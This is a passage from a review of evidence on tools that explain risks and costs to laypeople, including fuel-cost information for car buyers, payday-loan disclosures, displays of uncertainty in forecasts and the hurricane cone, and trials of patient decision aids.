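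In the first experiment, research assistants with tablets approached shoppers at seven Ford dealerships. Each shopper named at least two cars they were considering and said how far they drove and what they expected petrol to cost. The tablet then randomly assigned them either to a comparison group or to a group that saw three screens. The first screen explained the MPG illusion. The second gave the yearly and lifetime fuel costs of each car on the shopper's list, and the third showed how these costs varied between versions of the same model. To make the sums vivid, the tablet might show that a Ford Fiesta would save $8,689 over its lifetime compared with a Crown Victoria, the price of 8.7 tickets to Hawaii.

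The second experiment gave similar information online to people who planned to buy a car within six months. They had to answer a question about it correctly before continuing. Months later, the researchers asked people in both experiments what they had bought, and got usable answers from 375 dealership shoppers and 1,489 online participants.

Many of these people did need the information. Only 47% of the dealership shoppers and 33% of the online ones could say which of their two favourite cars was more economical. Most of the others gave the same fuel cost for both.

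Even so, people who got the information did not buy more economical cars on average. With 90% confidence, Allcott and Knittel could rule out an improvement of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one. When they reweighted the samples to resemble American car buyers in general, these limits rose to 3.14 and 0.62, so the online result is more convincing. They also found no effect among people who bought soon afterwards, had done little research or were unsure what they wanted.

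The information did briefly affect what people said they wanted. Immediately after seeing it, online shoppers leaned slightly more towards the more economical of their two cars, equivalent to a change from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. Oddly, they also rated fuel economy as less important than the comparison group did, and were willing to pay $238 less than that group for a car that did 15 more miles per gallon. Four to 18 months later, the researchers asked again about importance and willingness to pay, and the differences on fuel economy had disappeared.

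The information may still have helped some people choose better. The median online shopper estimated the fuel cost of their first-choice car almost exactly, and the median dealership shopper overestimated it by 20%, but individual errors were large and went in both directions. If one buyer learns that an economical car would save her less than she thought, and another learns that it would save him more, both may make better choices while average fuel economy stays the same. Allcott and Knittel looked for signs of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether it happened. Their result is mainly evidence against the idea that showing Americans the fuel costs would lead them to buy more economical cars.

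In the dealership experiment, only 22% of those who completed the first survey answered the second, though the losses were similar in both groups. Among those who had received the information, 48% said they remembered getting it, as did 16% of the comparison group, who had received nothing.

### Nudges in journals and in government

One disappointing experiment may be due to chance, so sceptics also point to a much larger set of trials. Many governments now have "nudge units", teams that use behavioural research to redesign letters, forms and reminders. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) obtained the results of every trial by two of the largest American units and analysed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. In a typical trial, a city might send householders a postcard encouraging them to repair their homes, then count how many did. The paper compared these trials with 26 that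 academics had published in journals.

| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect the median trial could reliably detect | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Average increase in the behaviour | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| The same increase as a proportion of the starting rate | 33.4% | 8.0% |

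DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the averages to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A trial that can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more needs an estimate of at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the trial can reach that threshold only by chance, and the published estimate will then be at least three times the true effect. Trials that miss the threshold tend to go unpublished. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

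An average effect of 1.4 percentage points means that 14 more people in every 1,000 do what the agency asks. That is worth having because rewording a letter costs almost nothing. DellaVigna and Linos also think behavioural science can do more than this figure suggests. They left out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and averaged all the versions of each letter, although an agency can keep only the best one.

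Most of these nudges tried to get people to do something, whereas a decision aid for the stroke tablet does not, so the 1.4-point effect cannot predict how well such an aid would work. But many experiments on simulators, defaults and formats have been as small as the academic trials in this comparison, and their effects may also shrink when the experiments are repeated on a large scale.

### Knowing how to save energy and wanting to

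Lack of knowledge may not be what stops people from saving energy at home. Science Media Centre Spain's *Attitudes influence energy savings at home more than income* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Zawadzki and colleagues of 100 studies, with more than 430,000 participants in 42 countries. Saving energy was more closely related to attitudes and moral feelings than to income and education, which hardly mattered.

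However, education is a poor stand-in for knowing which appliances use the most electricity. Carmen Valor Martínez, who assessed the study for the centre, groups knowledge with people's belief that they can save energy. She reports that this belief had the strongest association of all, but that does not show how much knowledge contributes. The studies were also correlational, so people may come to believe in saving energy because they already save it.

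The associations were weaker in studies that measured people's energy savings than in those that asked people about them. Valor suggests that people who care about the planet may exaggerate what they do, or may do conspicuous things that save little, such as switching off lights. The second explanation supports providing information, since these people are willing to act but have chosen the wrong action, much like Attari's participants. Valor adds that in experiments, personal advice about the equipment in someone's home increases savings.

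### Payday loans in dollars

The best counter-example to the sceptics comes from payday loans, small loans that Americans take out until their next payday. The fee is usually $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, or roughly 390% to 440% a year. Lenders must state this annual rate (the APR), but many borrowers confuse it with the fee and think they are paying 15%.

For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) persuaded a national chain of payday lenders to change the envelopes it used for borrowers' cash. One version compared the 443% APR on a payday loan with the rates on credit cards, car loans and mortgages. A second showed the total fees on a $300 loan, which were $45 for two weeks and $270 if the borrower kept renewing it for three months. The same debt on a credit card would cost $2.50 and $15 over those periods. A third showed how many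 times people typically renew a loan before paying it off. Other borrowers got the usual envelope. The trial included 1,441 borrowers at 77 shops, according to J-PAL's summary, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*.

Over the next four months, people who had seen their fees added up in dollars were 5.9 percentage points (11%) less likely to borrow in each pay period than the comparison group. That works out to about 48% borrowing in a typical period, against 54% of the comparison group. The average amount borrowed per period fell by $55 with the dollar total, $38 with the APR comparison and $28 with the repayment pattern. Half of the participants also received a savings planner with tips on cutting their spending, which made no difference.

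Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly than graduates. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report the opposite for legally required loan disclosures, which suggests that the form of a disclosure can affect who benefits.

An 11% fall leaves most of the borrowing in place. Bertrand and Morse do not say whether better disclosure would be enough to solve the problems with payday loans, but they point out that it is cheap. The records came from a single chain, so they would not show whether people borrowed from a competitor instead. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post on the study, adds that the lender did nothing to counter the message. If a law forced every lender to print these envelopes, some might train their staff to explain the figures away.

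### Why borrowers responded and car buyers did not

Timing is one difference. Borrowers got the figures along with their cash, and could decide whether to borrow again at the next payday. Car buyers might not choose for months, and by then the information no longer affected what online shoppers said they wanted. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who bought their cars soonest did not respond either.

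The sums of money were similar for cars and loans. The two cars on a shopper's list differed in fuel cost by an average of $523 a year in the dealership experiment and $245 in the online one, and renewing a $300 loan for three months cost $270. But money matters more in choosing a loan, which is little more than a sum of money and its price, than in choosing a car, which also has a size, a look and an engine. One research assistant noted that a shopper did not care much about fuel because he or she wanted a new Mustang "for enjoyment".

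Whether the information was new to people seems to matter less than one might expect. The fee was already on the wall of the loan shop and the APR was on the form. The only information borrowers could not easily have found or worked out was how long other people took to repay, and this had the smallest effect in reducing how much they borrowed. The most effective envelope showed the result of a calculation that borrowers could have done themselves. The letter about drug plans in Wisconsin also led more people to switch, although they could already have got its figures for free.

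Information is also more likely to change a choice when a better option is within reach. The Wisconsin patients could move to a cheaper plan with little effort. In a survey that Bertrand and Morse cite, 62% of payday borrowers had been turned down for a credit card, so most could not switch to one, but they could borrow less or not at all. About half of the car shoppers already preferred the more economical of their two cars, so the figures gave them no reason to change their minds.

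These explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments varied the four factors separately. A better test than comparing results for loans with results for cars would be to lend payday borrowers a tablet a month before they need money, or to hand car buyers an envelope as they sign.

### Changing rules instead of helping individuals

Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make a different objection in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. Both are behavioural scientists who spent years designing tools for individuals and now think this was a mistake. They use "i-frame" for treating a social problem as a matter of individuals' thinking and behaviour, and "s-frame" for treating it as a product of laws, prices and institutions. Carbon calculators, calorie labels and the better insurance websites that Johnson and colleagues designed are i-frame measures, while carbon taxes, sugar taxes and universal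 public health insurance are s-frame measures.

Even a tool that greatly changes behaviour may achieve little. When a Swiss supplier made a more expensive green electricity tariff the default, over 85% of households kept it for years. Yet this did not directly make the country's electricity greener, because the supplier assigned them existing green power, leaving less for other customers.

Chater and Loewenstein also compare countries and periods. Australians once saved less for retirement than Americans. Australia then required workers and employers to pay into pensions and banned almost all early withdrawals, and it is now among the best-prepared countries. Americans got advice, reminders and automatic enrolment, but half of American families still have no retirement savings. People in both countries are presumably equally tempted to spend money today, so the rules are a more likely cause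 of the difference. The countries also differ in other ways, but no one can randomly assign half a country to a new pension system. Chater and Loewenstein think this biases research towards letters and labels, which are easy to test in randomised trials.

The critics' more serious charge is that tools for individuals reduce support for new rules. The oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. The critics describe this as part of an effort to make climate change look like a matter of personal responsibility. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who heard about a possible green energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax. In Japan, a researcher randomly assigned some households to report their own energy-saving actions, and those households also became less supportive of a carbon tax.

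The evidence for this effect is mixed. One study of recycling had inconsistent results, and a meta-analysis found that acting in environmentally friendly ways reduced support for policies only slightly. When Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax increased. Disclosing a tool's limits may therefore reduce its political harm, though the makers of a carbon calculator have little reason to advertise how small its effect is.

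Chater and Loewenstein do not want to abandon tools for individuals, and they accept that many changes to rules fail or backfire. Their argument is strong for problems that a rule could remove. A regulator could ban insurance plans like C, which cost more than a rival in every year, and nobody would need a website to avoid them. The argument is much weaker for the stroke tablet, because regulators cannot use a tax or ban to decide how much muscle pain a particular patient should accept. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) likewise ask policy makers to work out which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

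The failure of an information tool does not always strengthen the case for a rule. The American government estimated that its fuel economy standards for 2011 to 2025 would cost $125 billion, prevent $61 billion of harm from pollution and oil dependence, and save car owners $540 billion, mostly in petrol. Without the savings to owners, the costs would exceed the benefits. The government's case therefore depends on buyers failing to choose those savings on their own, which it attributed partly to a lack of information.

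If ignorance or inattention kept people from buying more economical cars, information should have led them to buy such cars. Allcott and Knittel calculate that the kinds of ignorance and inattention their experiments addressed could justify raising average fuel economy by no more than about 1 mile per gallon in the dealership sample and 0.3 in the online one. The fuel-economy standards called for increases of 5.7 miles per gallon by 2016 and 16.2 by 2025, compared with 2005. The researchers acknowledge that buyers may make other mistakes that a few minutes with a tablet cannot correct. Still, their result weakens one of the main arguments for these standards, even though it makes Chater and Loewenstein's general case for rules look stronger.

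### Who can use the tools

A tool can work well in a trial and still not reach the people who need it most, as the low enrolment in the California Medicare trial suggested. Some of those people would struggle to use the tool even if they had it. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, about 25% of adults in the average OECD country and 34% in the United States scored at or below the first of five levels in numeracy. People at the first level can do simple sums with whole numbers or money and find a single figure in a table, but they may struggle with a problem that takes several steps, such as working out a proportion.

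Decision aids rarely seem to have these readers in mind. Richter, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, examined 198 Dutch aids. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and about a quarter of the Dutch population has limited health literacy. Most of the aids looked easy to read, with clear fonts and headings, but the content was harder:

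| Feature | Aids that had it, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Clear, readable font | 198 |
| Probabilities in numbers | 160 |
| Definitions of medical terms | 104 |
| Icon arrays | 92 |
| Time period for the risks | 68 |
| Short, simple sentences | 31 |
| Summary of key points after each section or page | 17 |
| Same risk described as both a gain and a loss | 10 |

More than half of the aids stated that patients had helped develop them, but only four mentioned patients with limited health literacy. Those four gave each option a letter, a picture and a page of its own, and contained no numbers. One stated that a knee infection "may occur very rarely", wording that advocates of plain numbers warn against. No one had yet tested whether these aids work.

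Better graphics may not close the gap in understanding between people with higher and lower health literacy. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024) asked women without breast cancer to imagine choosing a treatment for it. The women saw survival rates in a well-designed block of text, a bar chart or an icon array, and understanding was about the same for all three. Women with higher health literacy grasped the main point better, whatever the format. In a second experiment, women with lower health literacy felt better informed than the others when they saw the chances of side effects as a picture without a description, but that does not show they understood more.

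Supporters of decision aids reply that people with limited literacy have the most to gain from a good one. Richter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these aids helped people with limited health literacy more than they helped people with higher literacy, education or income. They also suggest that aids adapted for those with limited literacy can suit everyone else. Some readers want more detail, though. In one comparison of two aids on prostate cancer, patients learned slightly more from the longer one.

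In a 2010 Australian trial, Sian Smith, Lyndal Trevena and colleagues tested a decision aid on bowel-cancer screening that they had written for adults with little formal education, comparing it with the government's standard booklet. People given the aid scored an average of 6.5 out of 12 on knowledge, compared with 4.1 for those given the booklet, and 34% made an informed choice, compared with 12%. Fewer of them took the test (59%, compared with 75%). These readers could use figures that were presented carefully, and the information affected whether they took the test. But two-thirds of those given the aid still did not make an informed choice, and a health service that wanted more people to take the test would consider the aid a failure.

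Even a successful aid may fall out of use when the research ends. In a 2019 survey of people who had run trials of decision aids, fewer than half said their aid was still in use after the trial. Respondents blamed a lack of money and infrastructure, and clinicians who disagreed with what the aid told patients. More money could pay for updates and for staff to hand out the aid, but doctors who think it is wrong will probably still not use it.

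## Whether tools should show how uncertain their numbers are

Clinicians who reject a decision aid as wrong may have a point, because every figure in it is an estimate. One side of this debate thinks tools should make this clear. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles warns that the media often report very uncertain estimates as if they were exact, and that people may later feel misled.

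Opponents of showing uncertainty fear that ranges will confuse people or make them trust the source less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues give examples in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). One group of researchers argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. The American national academies warned in a report that people may take uncertainty as a sign of poor science. Physicians worry about overwhelming their patients, and journalists often leave uncertainty out.

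### Chance and doubt

With the stroke tablet, 3 in 100 people have a stroke over ten years. Even if that figure is exactly right, nobody knows which three it will be, because that depends on chance. The figure itself is also uncertain. It comes from a study of a limited number of patients, and the true figure might be anywhere between 2 and 5 in 100. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. A larger trial would reduce it, but would not reduce the role of chance.

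Uncertainty matters a great deal when a treatment that seems to help might do harm. Suppose an estimated 4 in 100 people have a stroke without a tablet and 3 in 100 have one with it, but the true figure with the tablet could be as low as 2 or as high as 5. The tablet could then prevent two strokes per 100 people who take it, or cause one. A leaflet that gives only the 4 and the 3 leaves out both possibilities.

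However, a patient who must decide today and wants only to lower her chance of a stroke needs just the best estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future, so showing a range could discourage some patients from taking a tablet that would probably help them. A range is more useful to a patient who can wait for a better trial.

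When one picture shows both a risk and the uncertainty about it, readers can easily confuse the two. To show that "between 2 and 5 in 100" people have a stroke, a designer might colour two icons fully and three faintly. Some readers will think the three faint people have mild strokes, and others will think only those three have an unknown outcome, when all hundred do. It is clearer to write "3 in 100 people have a stroke" and add, as a separate sentence, "the true number could be between 2 and 5".

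Merging chance and doubt does less harm when people only need to know what will probably happen. A bus may arrive later than predicted because of traffic, which is chance, or because the tracking system has its position wrong, which is doubt. Passengers deciding when to leave home do not need to know which.

### Five ways to show uncertainty

Suppose a bus will most likely arrive in 10 minutes. An app could show the uncertainty in any of these ways:

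| Method | What the passenger sees |
|---|---|
| Numeric range | "10 minutes (between 7 and 15)" |
| Verbal caveat | "10 minutes, but it could be somewhat earlier or later" |
| Error bar | A dot at 10 minutes on a timeline, with a line through it from 7 to 15 |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 or 50 dots stacked along the timeline, most of them near 10 minutes |
| Animated draws | One mark that keeps jumping to another possible arrival time, such as 9, 12, 8 and 11 minutes |

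The numeric range and the error bar give the same limits, but neither shows how likely the bus is to arrive within them. This matters because a designer can draw a 50% range or a much wider 95% range from the same forecast. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites research in which people acted more cautiously when they saw the 95% range.

In a quantile dotplot, each dot represents an equally likely outcome, so a bus passenger can find a probability by counting dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. If two dots lie to the left of 8 minutes, someone who reaches the stop in 8 minutes has a 10% chance of missing the bus. A plot with 50 dots is more precise, because each stands for a 2% chance, but the dots take longer to count.

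Animating a bus forecast as a series of possible arrival times makes it hard to mistake the forecast for a promise. But viewers have to watch for some time to learn how often the bus comes early, and they may miss rare outcomes, as users of investment simulators do.

### What ranges do to trust

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of people out of work as 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure. A second also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

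On a seven-point scale, people's average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat. The gap between the first two was small enough to be due to chance. The range did not affect trust in the people who wrote the report, while the caveat lowered it slightly, from 4.6 to 4.2. The caveat may have done worse because it set no limits. A reader could take "somewhat higher or lower" to mean a few thousand people or half a million.

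In the second experiment, the researchers made some ranges half as wide and others twice as wide, and changed the caveat to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Less encouragingly for advocates of openness, this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range without taking in its width, which shows how uncertain the number is. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with.

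Small changes in format sometimes mattered more. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but adding "±99,000", which means the same thing, reduced it by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, on migration, neither format significantly reduced trust, so the difference may not be reliable. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because people did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

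Migration is divisive in Britain, and people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less. But they reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment on the BBC News website answered questions about it. Some had read that the rate rose from 3.8% to 3.9%, and others that it rose to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range included the old rate, so a careful reader might have doubted that the rate had risen. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

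When the researchers pooled the first four experiments, numeric ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal caveats lowered it by 0.55. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because the number is less exact than it looked. A loss of trust in the source would be a better reason to leave the range out, but ranges hardly affected that trust, while caveats lowered it by 0.21. Several of the researchers worked at the Winton Centre, which favours openness, but they registered their plan for the fourth experiment in advance.

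Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). Showing a numeric range around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source.

There is less evidence on graphics. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) found few studies of how showing uncertainty affects trust in maps. In one of these studies, on COVID-19 forecasts, people's trust rose as the display included more forecasts, then levelled off and fell as it became more complicated. This gives some support to the fear that people will find uncertainty overwhelming, though trust may have fallen because the display was cluttered.

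### Salting the roads

Trust matters less if people can't use the information. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested whether people can use it. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in full. In the first experiment, 304 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of game money. Not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

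Not salting costs 6,000 × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance of freezing, so the best policy is to salt when *p* is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. The manager cannot tell from a forecast low of 35°F whether the chance of freezing is above or below 17%.

| Forecast | Average daily loss compared with the best policy | Trust in the forecast, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
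| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and freezing on "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

Students who saw a probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. Showing the probability as a percentage or as a count made little difference. Advice without a probability did not significantly help, although it was always the best advice given the costs in the game. In a second experiment, explaining the advice did not raise trust in it either.

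People also suspect that a forecast is uncertain even when the forecaster doesn't say so. Among students who described salting below a certain forecast temperature, the most common cut-off was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. They were allowing for error without knowing how much to expect.

LeClerc also raised the average error of the forecasts from about 3°F to 6.5°F for half of the days. Everyone's decisions got worse, but less so for students who saw probabilities. These students trusted the forecasts more throughout, but the drop in their trust after bad forecasts was not significantly smaller than other students'. LeClerc therefore goes a little too far in describing probabilities as a kind of insulation against distrust.

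The figures in the table come only from the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who started with the inaccurate ones, no format made a significant difference to decisions or trust. Perhaps people stop paying attention to a forecaster whose first forecasts are inaccurate.

The other limit concerns small risks. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted the roads less often than students who did not, probably because a one-in-five chance looked too small to spend money on. To try to correct this, LeClerc gave students in a third experiment both the probability and the advice. They made better decisions overall than students who saw only a temperature, but on days with these small risks they still left the roads unsalted 51% to 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the temperature-only students.

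These were psychology students with an average age of about 19. Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that numeric probabilities benefit a broad range of users and that the benefits do not depend on higher education.

### Catching the bus

The chance of freezing is a single number, but a bus can arrive at any moment over a quarter of an hour. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) compared ten ways of showing this uncertainty on a phone. Each of the 408 participants used one display to make 40 decisions about when to go to the stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute waiting at the stop. After each decision they saw when the bus came, and at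 the end the researchers converted their coins into a cash bonus.

By the last decision, people with a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. People did nearly as well with a 20-dot plot or a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. Earlier researchers had thought such curves too difficult for the public.

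Written probabilities gave mixed results. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving helped little more than showing no uncertainty, while versions with 60% or 99% did better. Each sentence can give only one probability and its matching time. The most useful probability depends on how much the passenger minds waiting or being late, and a dotplot lets each passenger choose it.

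Practice seems to have been essential. People with the best displays improved by about 5 points over the 40 decisions, while people with the plain display hardly improved. That gain was roughly as large as the best displays' final lead over the plain one. A patient who sees a dotplot once, before an operation, can't learn from repeated use as a commuter can.

### Doubts that have no number

Forecasters sometimes doubt a forecast for reasons they can't quantify, such as a model that ignores the season. Fygenson and colleagues tested whether people take this kind of doubt into account. In three experiments, 923 people played an electricity operator who had to decide whether to cut the power before strong winds could start a wildfire. They saw a chart of the expected wind speed with a shaded 50% range. Some charts also showed whether the forecasters had high or low confidence in the prediction,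 either in words or through colour, blur or transparency.

The confidence levels changed people's decisions, as they had in earlier research with simpler charts, and several of the visual versions worked about as well as words. But this does not show that the decisions were better. The researchers set the outcomes, and therefore the cash bonuses, to match the probabilities in the chart regardless of the forecasters' confidence, so a player who ignored the confidence level could have earned just as much.

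### Reading the hurricane cone

The best-known graphic of uncertainty is probably the "cone of uncertainty" that American forecasters publish when a hurricane approaches. The National Hurricane Center (2026) builds the cone by drawing a circle around each point on the storm's forecast path, large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecasting errors over the past five years, and then outlining all the circles. In the Atlantic, the 2026 circles have a radius of 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 five days ahead. The cone widens because forecasters are less sure of the later positions. It does not show the size of the storm, and the storm's centre will be outside the circle for a given hour about a third of the time.

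Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, surveyed 2,847 people in Florida. Forty-eight per cent said the cone showed every path the storm's centre could take, and 44% said it showed the storm's size. Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions correctly. Comprehension was poor, but many of the wrong answers may reflect confusion rather than firm belief, because people who guessed would get each question wrong half the time.

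*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) gives clearer evidence that the cone's shape itself misleads people. In the experiment, 179 students in Utah saw either the cone or a set of lines, each showing a possible path of the storm. Seventy per cent of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines.

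The lines caused a different mistake, which was to give too much weight to whether a location lay on a line. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. They chose the rig nearer the centre of the forecast almost every time when it lay on one of the lines, but only 56% of the time when the other rig lay on a line instead. The lines are a sample of possible paths, so lying between two of them doesn't make a rig safer.

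Animation might prevent this, because no single line stays on the screen. Witt, Clegg and colleagues (2020) found that, compared with the cone, moving paths led people to consider evacuating towns farther from the most likely track. That is an improvement if people wrongly think they are safe outside the cone, but it could also lead to needless evacuations. Journalists in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) suggested other replacements for the cone, including a map of a thousand simulated paths and colours showing the chance of hurricane-force winds in each area.

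The National Hurricane Center is keeping the cone but trying out a new version in 2026. It uses ellipses instead of circles to account for errors in the storm's speed separately from errors in its direction, and it covers 90% of past errors of each kind. Fewer storms should move outside it. But it still widens with time, so people may go on thinking the storm is growing.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

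The results so far favour showing a numeric range beside the best estimate and give little support to vague caveats. They are a weaker guide for medical tools, because patients often decide only once and there may be no payoff that shows whether they chose correctly. Both of the reviews that Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared recommend more research on showing uncertainty in these tools.

Researchers could first test whether people use the width of a range, in a game with real money. Players would choose between two treatments, and could pay for a further trial before choosing. The best estimates would stay the same while the widths of the ranges varied. Paying makes sense only if the range is wide enough for the new trial to change the choice. If players paid for the trial equally often whether the ranges were narrow or wide, that would show they had not understood the ranges.

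A second experiment would follow real patients deciding whether to take a treatment like the stroke tablet. Researchers would randomly assign them to see the best estimate alone, the estimate with a numeric range, or the estimate with a verbal caveat. They would check whether patients could distinguish the chance of an outcome from uncertainty about that chance, what they chose, and whether the choice fitted what they had said mattered to them. To detect a loss of trust as small as 0.15 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 700 patients in each group.

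The most important measurement would come after new research changed the estimate. The researchers would send every patient the new figure and ask again how much they trusted the source. If the case for openness is right, patients who saw only "3 in 100" will feel misled if the figure becomes 5 in 100, but patients who saw "between 2 and 5" will not. The critics would have the better case if both groups lost the same amount of trust, or if the patients who saw the range trusted the source less from the start and never caught up.

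## Whether patient decision aids change what people choose

Researchers have run more trials of patient decision aids than of any other tool for explaining risks to laypeople. The largest collection is the 2024 edition of Cochrane's review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, which covers 209 trials and 107,698 people. It provides strong evidence that aids increase patients' knowledge. The evidence on whether aids change what patients choose is more limited, and much of it depends on a measure that researchers dispute.

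### What 209 trials found

The review's trials covered 71 subjects. The most common was treatment for heart and circulatory disease, with 22 trials, and many other trials dealt with cancer screening, cancer treatment, mental health or joint replacement. Each trial compared an aid with "usual care", which could mean general information, a risk estimate, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated subject, or nothing.

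The reviewers excluded trials of hypothetical choices, so everyone in the review faced a real decision about their own care or a relative's. They also excluded trials that compared one aid with another, so the review can show whether having an aid is better than not having one, but not whether plain numbers, gist summaries or values exercises work best. *Comparative effectiveness of decision aids for cancer screening*, an overview of earlier reviews, found only four that compared formats, and those four could not identify a best format.

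Henrard (2024), in *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients*, a Belgian general practitioner's appraisal of the Cochrane review, gives the results for each group:

| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the risks accurately | 281 in 1,000 people | 532 in 1,000 | 25 | High |
| Knowledge, from 0 to 100 | 58.6 | 70.3 | 107 | High |
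| Left the decision to the clinician | 257 in 1,000 | 188 in 1,000 | 21 | High |
| Made an informed choice that matched their values | 295 in 1,000 | 481 in 1,000 | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret, from 0 to 100 | 15.6 | 14.5 (no clear difference) | 22 | High |

The reviewers pooled the trials and found that people with a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher on knowledge than people without one. Those with an aid were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, but nearly half still got them wrong. They also scored about 10 points lower on feeling uninformed and 8 points lower on feeling unclear about their values, both on scales from 0 to 100.

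Consultations lasted only 1.5 minutes longer when doctor and patient used the decision aid together. When patients used it beforehand, the length of the consultation did not clearly change.

The reviewers judged 34 of the 209 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and could not tell for many others. They found it unclear in 161 trials whether patients and staff knew who had received an aid, and in 100 whether the researchers had reported all their results. Patients can usually tell that they have been given extra help, which may make them say they feel better informed but is less likely to make them answer a factual question correctly.

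The gains in knowledge may not last, and most trials tested people too soon after they used the aid to tell. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues reviewed 58 trials in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (2023) and found that aids modestly increased knowledge at first. In the four trials that tested people again one to six months later, the gain was about a third as large and no longer statistically significant. Losing this knowledge does little harm if the patient has already made a good decision, but it is a problem for someone who has to decide again each year.

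### Which choices change

The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, which covered 105 trials, has the clearest figures on choices. The ratio in this table is the share of people who chose an option with an aid, divided by the share who chose it without one. The last column applies that ratio to an imaginary group in which 40 in 100 people would choose the option under usual care.

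| Choice | Trials | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | With an aid, if 40 in 100 chose it without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 34 in 100 |
| Blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 35 in 100 |
| Starting a new diabetes medicine | 4 | 1.65 | 1.06 to 2.56 | 66 in 100 |

People who used decision aids were less likely to choose elective surgery (non-emergency surgery scheduled in advance), but the difference was statistically significant only after the reviewers removed a trial of women with a gene for breast cancer who were considering preventive mastectomy. For most other tests and screening programmes, aids made no difference to what people chose.

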